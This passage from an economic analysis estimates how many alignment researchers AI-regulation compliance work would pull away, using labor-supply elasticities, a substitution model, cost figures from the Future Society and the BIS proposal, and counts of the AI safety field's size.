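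Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, found a similar effect in the Netherlands, where a tax scheme paid part of the wages of research staff. Using data on firms from 1997 to 2004, they estimated that a 10% increase in the share of wages the scheme covered raised those wages by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. This is weaker evidence of scarcity than Goolsbee's, since employees may simply have bargained for part of the subsidy.

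Hiring by large companies can also hurt other employers. *Defensive Hiring* found that when established firms spent more on research, productivity at other firms in the same industry tended to grow more slowly. The link was stronger where the supply of researchers was less elastic. This is a correlation, but it would be expected if the large firms were taking researchers whom the others needed.

None of these studies measured alignment researchers, so 0.5 remains a guess. The true figure could be higher, because a good machine-learning engineer might be able to switch to alignment within months, whereas an aeronautical engineer needs years of formal training. It could also be much lower for the most experienced researchers, because higher pay can't quickly increase the number of people with ten years' experience.

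### How pay affects the research-level share

The share of compliance work that needs researchers depends partly on how companies divide the tasks. When researchers are expensive, a company has a reason to give more of each task to a programme manager and ask a researcher only to check the result.

Economists often describe this kind of choice with a constant-elasticity production function. Let R be the number of researchers and G the number of generalists. With equal weights, the compliance work they produce together is

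Q = (½R^ρ + ½G^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily one kind of worker can replace the other, but the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is usually easier to work with. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to generalists' pay, a company minimising its costs reduces its ratio of researchers to generalists by about σ per cent.

The company gets its work done most cheaply when an extra dollar buys the same amount of work from either group. For this function, that happens when

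R/G = (researcher's pay / generalist's pay)^(−σ)

If researchers earn three times as much and σ is 0.5, the ratio is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and researchers make up 37% of the staff. If σ is 2, the ratio is 1/9 and researchers make up 10%. The table also includes σ = 1 and a smaller pay gap of 2.1 times.

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers earn the same | Researchers earn 2.1 times as much | Researchers earn 3 times as much |
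|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 10% |

The smaller gap fits the evidence better. In Anthropic's advertisements, the middle of the pay range for an alignment researcher was twice that for a programme manager. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed €424,906 a year for a research scientist or professional red-teamer and €200,000 for operations and legal staff, a ratio of 2.1. The company has much less to gain from substituting lawyers for researchers, because its advertised pay for the two overlaps.

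In the example, alignment loses 22 people at 37% and 6 at 10%. Nobody has measured σ for compliance work, and it must vary a lot between tasks. It is high for summarising a risk assessment and close to zero for working out whether a model deceived its testers.

The pay rise that compliance itself causes makes little difference, and the existing pay gap matters far more. In the example, the rise is 3%, which would lower the researchers' share from 10% to about 9.5% even if σ were 2.

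The function also holds the quality of the work constant whatever the mix of staff, so a company that hires mostly generalists and files poor reports would seem to have a high σ.

Companies may also use more researchers than the function predicts. A compliance manager who hires a programme manager has to pay the salary from her own budget. If she borrows an alignment researcher for two weeks, the alignment team usually keeps paying him, so she gets his time for free. A developer could fix this by charging departments for researchers' time, though the paperwork might be unpopular.

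### Published estimates of the amount of work

Estimates of H are scarce. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't contain one. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code says only that companies should put a lot of time and money into dealing with systemic risks. Germany's statistics office did publish a compliance estimate in 2024, of about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards, but it was for a high-risk system, not a frontier model.

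The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, produced the most useful figures for frontier models. It published them in December 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating, and based them on the strictest draft then under discussion. It assumed that each new model would need five extra full-time staff for internal evaluations: three operations and legal officers, and two research scientists or red-teamers. Research-level staff would therefore make up 40% of those added for internal evaluations.

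The Future Society put the job at three months for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a third longer for every tenfold increase in computing power. A model at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would need the five people for about 5.3 months. That comes to 2.2 FTE for a year, including 0.9 FTE of researchers' time.

The Future Society gave the other costs only in money. Documentation and a quality management system cost €360,000 per model, which would pay for 1.8 FTE of compliance staff at €200,000 a year each. External evaluation of a 10²⁶ model cost €410,201, nearly enough for one more researcher at the salary above. Each release would then take about five FTE in total, including 1.9 FTE of researchers.

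If ten companies each released two such models a year, the total would be about 100 FTE, including 37 researchers. The Future Society counted only work on top of what companies already did, so these figures already account for b. With the same guesses as before for automation and k, alignment would lose about 19 people, or 9 if none of the outside evaluators would ever have worked on it. The first figure is almost the same as the illustrative example's result, but only by coincidence.

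This estimate may be too high. A fee for external evaluation also covers computing and overheads, so it wouldn't pay for a whole researcher. The Future Society also based its researcher's salary on an Anthropic advertisement for a cyber specialist, and most cyber specialists come from the security industry. But the figures leave out much that the final laws require, such as six-monthly updates of Model Reports and root-cause analyses of incidents. Doubling the work to allow for these would raise the loss to 37 people, or about 6% of a field of 600.

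The Future Society also wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to present compliance as cheap. It estimated that compliance for a 10²⁶ model would cost 0.07% of the total investment. But it tried to err on the high side, for instance by using San Francisco salaries and assuming that a model would fail its first external evaluation. The figure of two researchers out of five was also an assumption, informed by interviews with experts at AI companies and testing organisations, and nobody had yet observed a company doing the work.

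A company that spends €2 billion on a model won't drop a legally required test because an evaluator wants another €50,000 a year. So if researchers are scarce, employers with small budgets are the most likely to go without them, and many of those employers work on alignment.

Regulators need researchers too, but H in the table doesn't include them. The EU's two AI safety and compliance units expect about 40 new posts in 2027. If 30% of these need research skill, regulators would hire 12 researchers, and at the same k alignment would lose another 8. The number could well be lower, because most of the safety unit's current staff have technical backgrounds in fields such as cybersecurity.

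### Estimates of paperwork hours

The American estimates mostly concern reporting. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) covered planned training runs, the security of model weights and the results of any red-teaming a company had done, including on biological weapons and on whether a model could copy itself. It would not have required companies to run new tests. A developer that stopped meeting the criteria would still have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

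BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, all "well-resourced technology companies", according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. With 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each. At 2,000 hours per working year, the entire industry would need the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees.

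*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three business groups told BIS this estimate was far too low. The head of Pundi X, a company that helps shops take payment in cryptocurrency, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. If an employee costs $200,000, that would pay for three or four people per company, or 43 to 61 across all 15. Businesses that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and a cryptocurrency firm has no obvious reason to know how long these reports take.

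Rinehart also asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. For the first year of the BIS rule, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours per company, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart concludes from these and other answers that official estimates are probably too low.

The models' estimates are weak evidence. None of the models had records of how long such work had taken anyone, and their answers for the same rule differ by a factor of four. ChatGPT's figure is below the official one. Any agreement between the models may only reflect the same complaints about red tape in similar training data. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and treats the models' answers as a gut check.

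Even the highest of these answers would make little difference to alignment. At 1,140 hours each, 15 companies would need fewer than nine FTE between them, and compliance staff could do most of that work. The hours spent running tests and judging the results matter more, but the BIS estimate doesn't cover them.

California's economists went further and assumed no research-level work at all. They estimated that a company would need 120 hours to assess the risks of its handling of personal data under new privacy rules, and they priced those hours at the average pay of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. Leaving out researchers is reasonable for a privacy assessment at an ordinary business, but doing the same for a frontier developer would mean assuming from the start that compliance takes no researchers from alignment.

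Official estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 of them. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on an analyst's judgement and rarely check the figure afterwards.

Adding separate estimates for each state's law would also count some of the same researchers' hours more than once. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster points out, so a company can write one set of documents for both states.

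### Work that companies would do anyway

The value of b varies greatly between developers. Anthropic's alignment researchers were assessing new models before any of these laws applied, so b might be 0.8 there, compared with 0.1 at a company that had never tested a model for deception. If each needs ten researchers for its compliance work, the laws account for two of them at Anthropic and nine at the other company.

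New York's law accepts a system card with the required information as a transparency report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so researchers don't have to write up their results twice.

The Future Society makes a similar point about Europe. Companies already trained their models to filter harmful speech because customers wanted it and other laws required it. The Future Society therefore left this work out of its estimate and counted only evaluations, documentation and quality management. Applying a b of 0.5 to its figures for H would subtract the same work twice and understate the loss by half.

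What a company did before a law is an imperfect guide to what it would do now without one. Suppose a developer ran thorough tests voluntarily in 2025 but would have cut them in 2027 to keep up with a faster competitor. From then on, the law is the only reason for those tests, so b falls even though nobody's job has changed. Conversely, a careful company might choose to test more than the law requires as models get more dangerous, which would raise b.

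The formula also counts every hour of work that the law adds as an hour lost to alignment. This overstates the loss when the work itself improves safety, as Karnofsky found with Anthropic's report on its safeguards.

### The size of the field

How much a loss of 18 people matters depends on the size of the field. The figure of 600 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations and estimates the full-time equivalents at each. Its estimates total 620 technical staff at 68 active organisations and 489 non-technical staff at 45, which it rounds to 600 and 500.

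The technical count is broader than alignment because it includes people who work on security and on tests for misuse. The author found organisations with an AI search tool, visited their websites and guessed how many people worked on safety. The results table lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. Readers objected that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations, so it misses many academics who do the same research without calling it AI safety. One reader expected the analysis to have left out more people than it wrongly included, and the author largely agreed.

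The figures for the AI companies are the most doubtful. The analysis gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, or 85 in total. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own rough count in March 2026, and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her count as about 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

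Olson's total is more than four times as high as the earlier one, and the OpenAI figure is thirteen times as high. Some of this may be growth in the six months between the two counts, but definitions probably explain most of it. As Mentat points out, the column doesn't define safety work. Someone who stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice works full-time on safety but isn't an alignment researcher.

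| Measure of the field | Technical staff | Share that a loss of 18 represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 count, rounded | 600 | 3% |
| The same, after growing 21% a year until December 2026 | About 760 | 2.4% |
| 2025 count with Olson's figure for the AI companies | About 910 | 2% |

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the period since 2010. At that rate, a field of 600 gains about 125 people in a year, so losing 18 would set it back by roughly seven weeks. The loss is fairly small by all three measures.

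The loss wouldn't be spread evenly, though, because the laws apply to frontier developers, whose own alignment researchers know the models best. If all 18 came from the companies, they would be 5% of Olson's 373 but 21% of the 85 in the earlier count. The disagreement about the companies' headcounts matters much more for their own teams than for the field as a whole. Losing a fifth of the people who can study the strongest unreleased models would be serious, because researchers elsewhere can't easily take over that work.

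### Plenty of newcomers, too few senior researchers

The field has plenty of newcomers. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, several times the number of jobs in the 2025 count. The number of individuals is smaller, since some people do more than one fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which looked at more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had moved directly between two of the technical programmes, MATS and SPAR. It found equally strong links among governance programmes, so many people seem to settle on either technical or policy work quite early.

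MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Among applicants who completed every stage in 2025, the rate was about 7%. Some of the applicants MATS rejects could presumably learn to run evaluations.

This weakens one assumption behind the formula for k, which is that pay adjusts until everyone who wants a research job at the going rate has one. If hundreds of capable juniors are waiting for a research job, a developer can hire one of them to run tests without raising pay or taking anyone from an alignment team, so k is close to zero for that hire.

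Alignment is short of people who can supervise juniors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the lack of senior researchers was holding back the field's growth. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations with money to hire look for people who need hardly any help. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, each round places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, an average of about 1.2 fellows per mentor.

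The interviews are impressions from a small sample, and MATS has an interest in what employers say they lack because it trains researchers. MATS also accepted only 27% of those who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 round, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of mentors. Many of them may not have been experienced enough, or MATS may have had no room for them.

AI seems to be making experience more valuable. The managers told MATS Research that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The managers expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. The same may happen in compliance.

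A headcount can understate how much work alignment loses. Suppose a senior researcher supervises three juniors, who get half as much done without her. If she leaves for compliance, alignment loses her own work and that of one and a half juniors, the equivalent of 2.5 researchers.

The two groups also need different values of k. If ε is 0.1 for senior researchers, because it takes years to become one, and 2 for juniors, then with η at 1, k is 0.91 for seniors and 0.33 for juniors. If 9 of the 27 researchers in the original example are senior and 18 are junior, alignment loses about 8 seniors and 6 juniors. That is 14 people compared with the earlier 18, but if each senior counts as 2.5 researchers, the field loses the work of about 26.

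A company can change this mix by dividing the work differently. If juniors run the tests and senior researchers only choose the tests and review the results, the same job might need 3 seniors and 24 juniors. Alignment would then lose the work of about 15 researchers. In the first year or two, training the juniors could use up much of the time saved.
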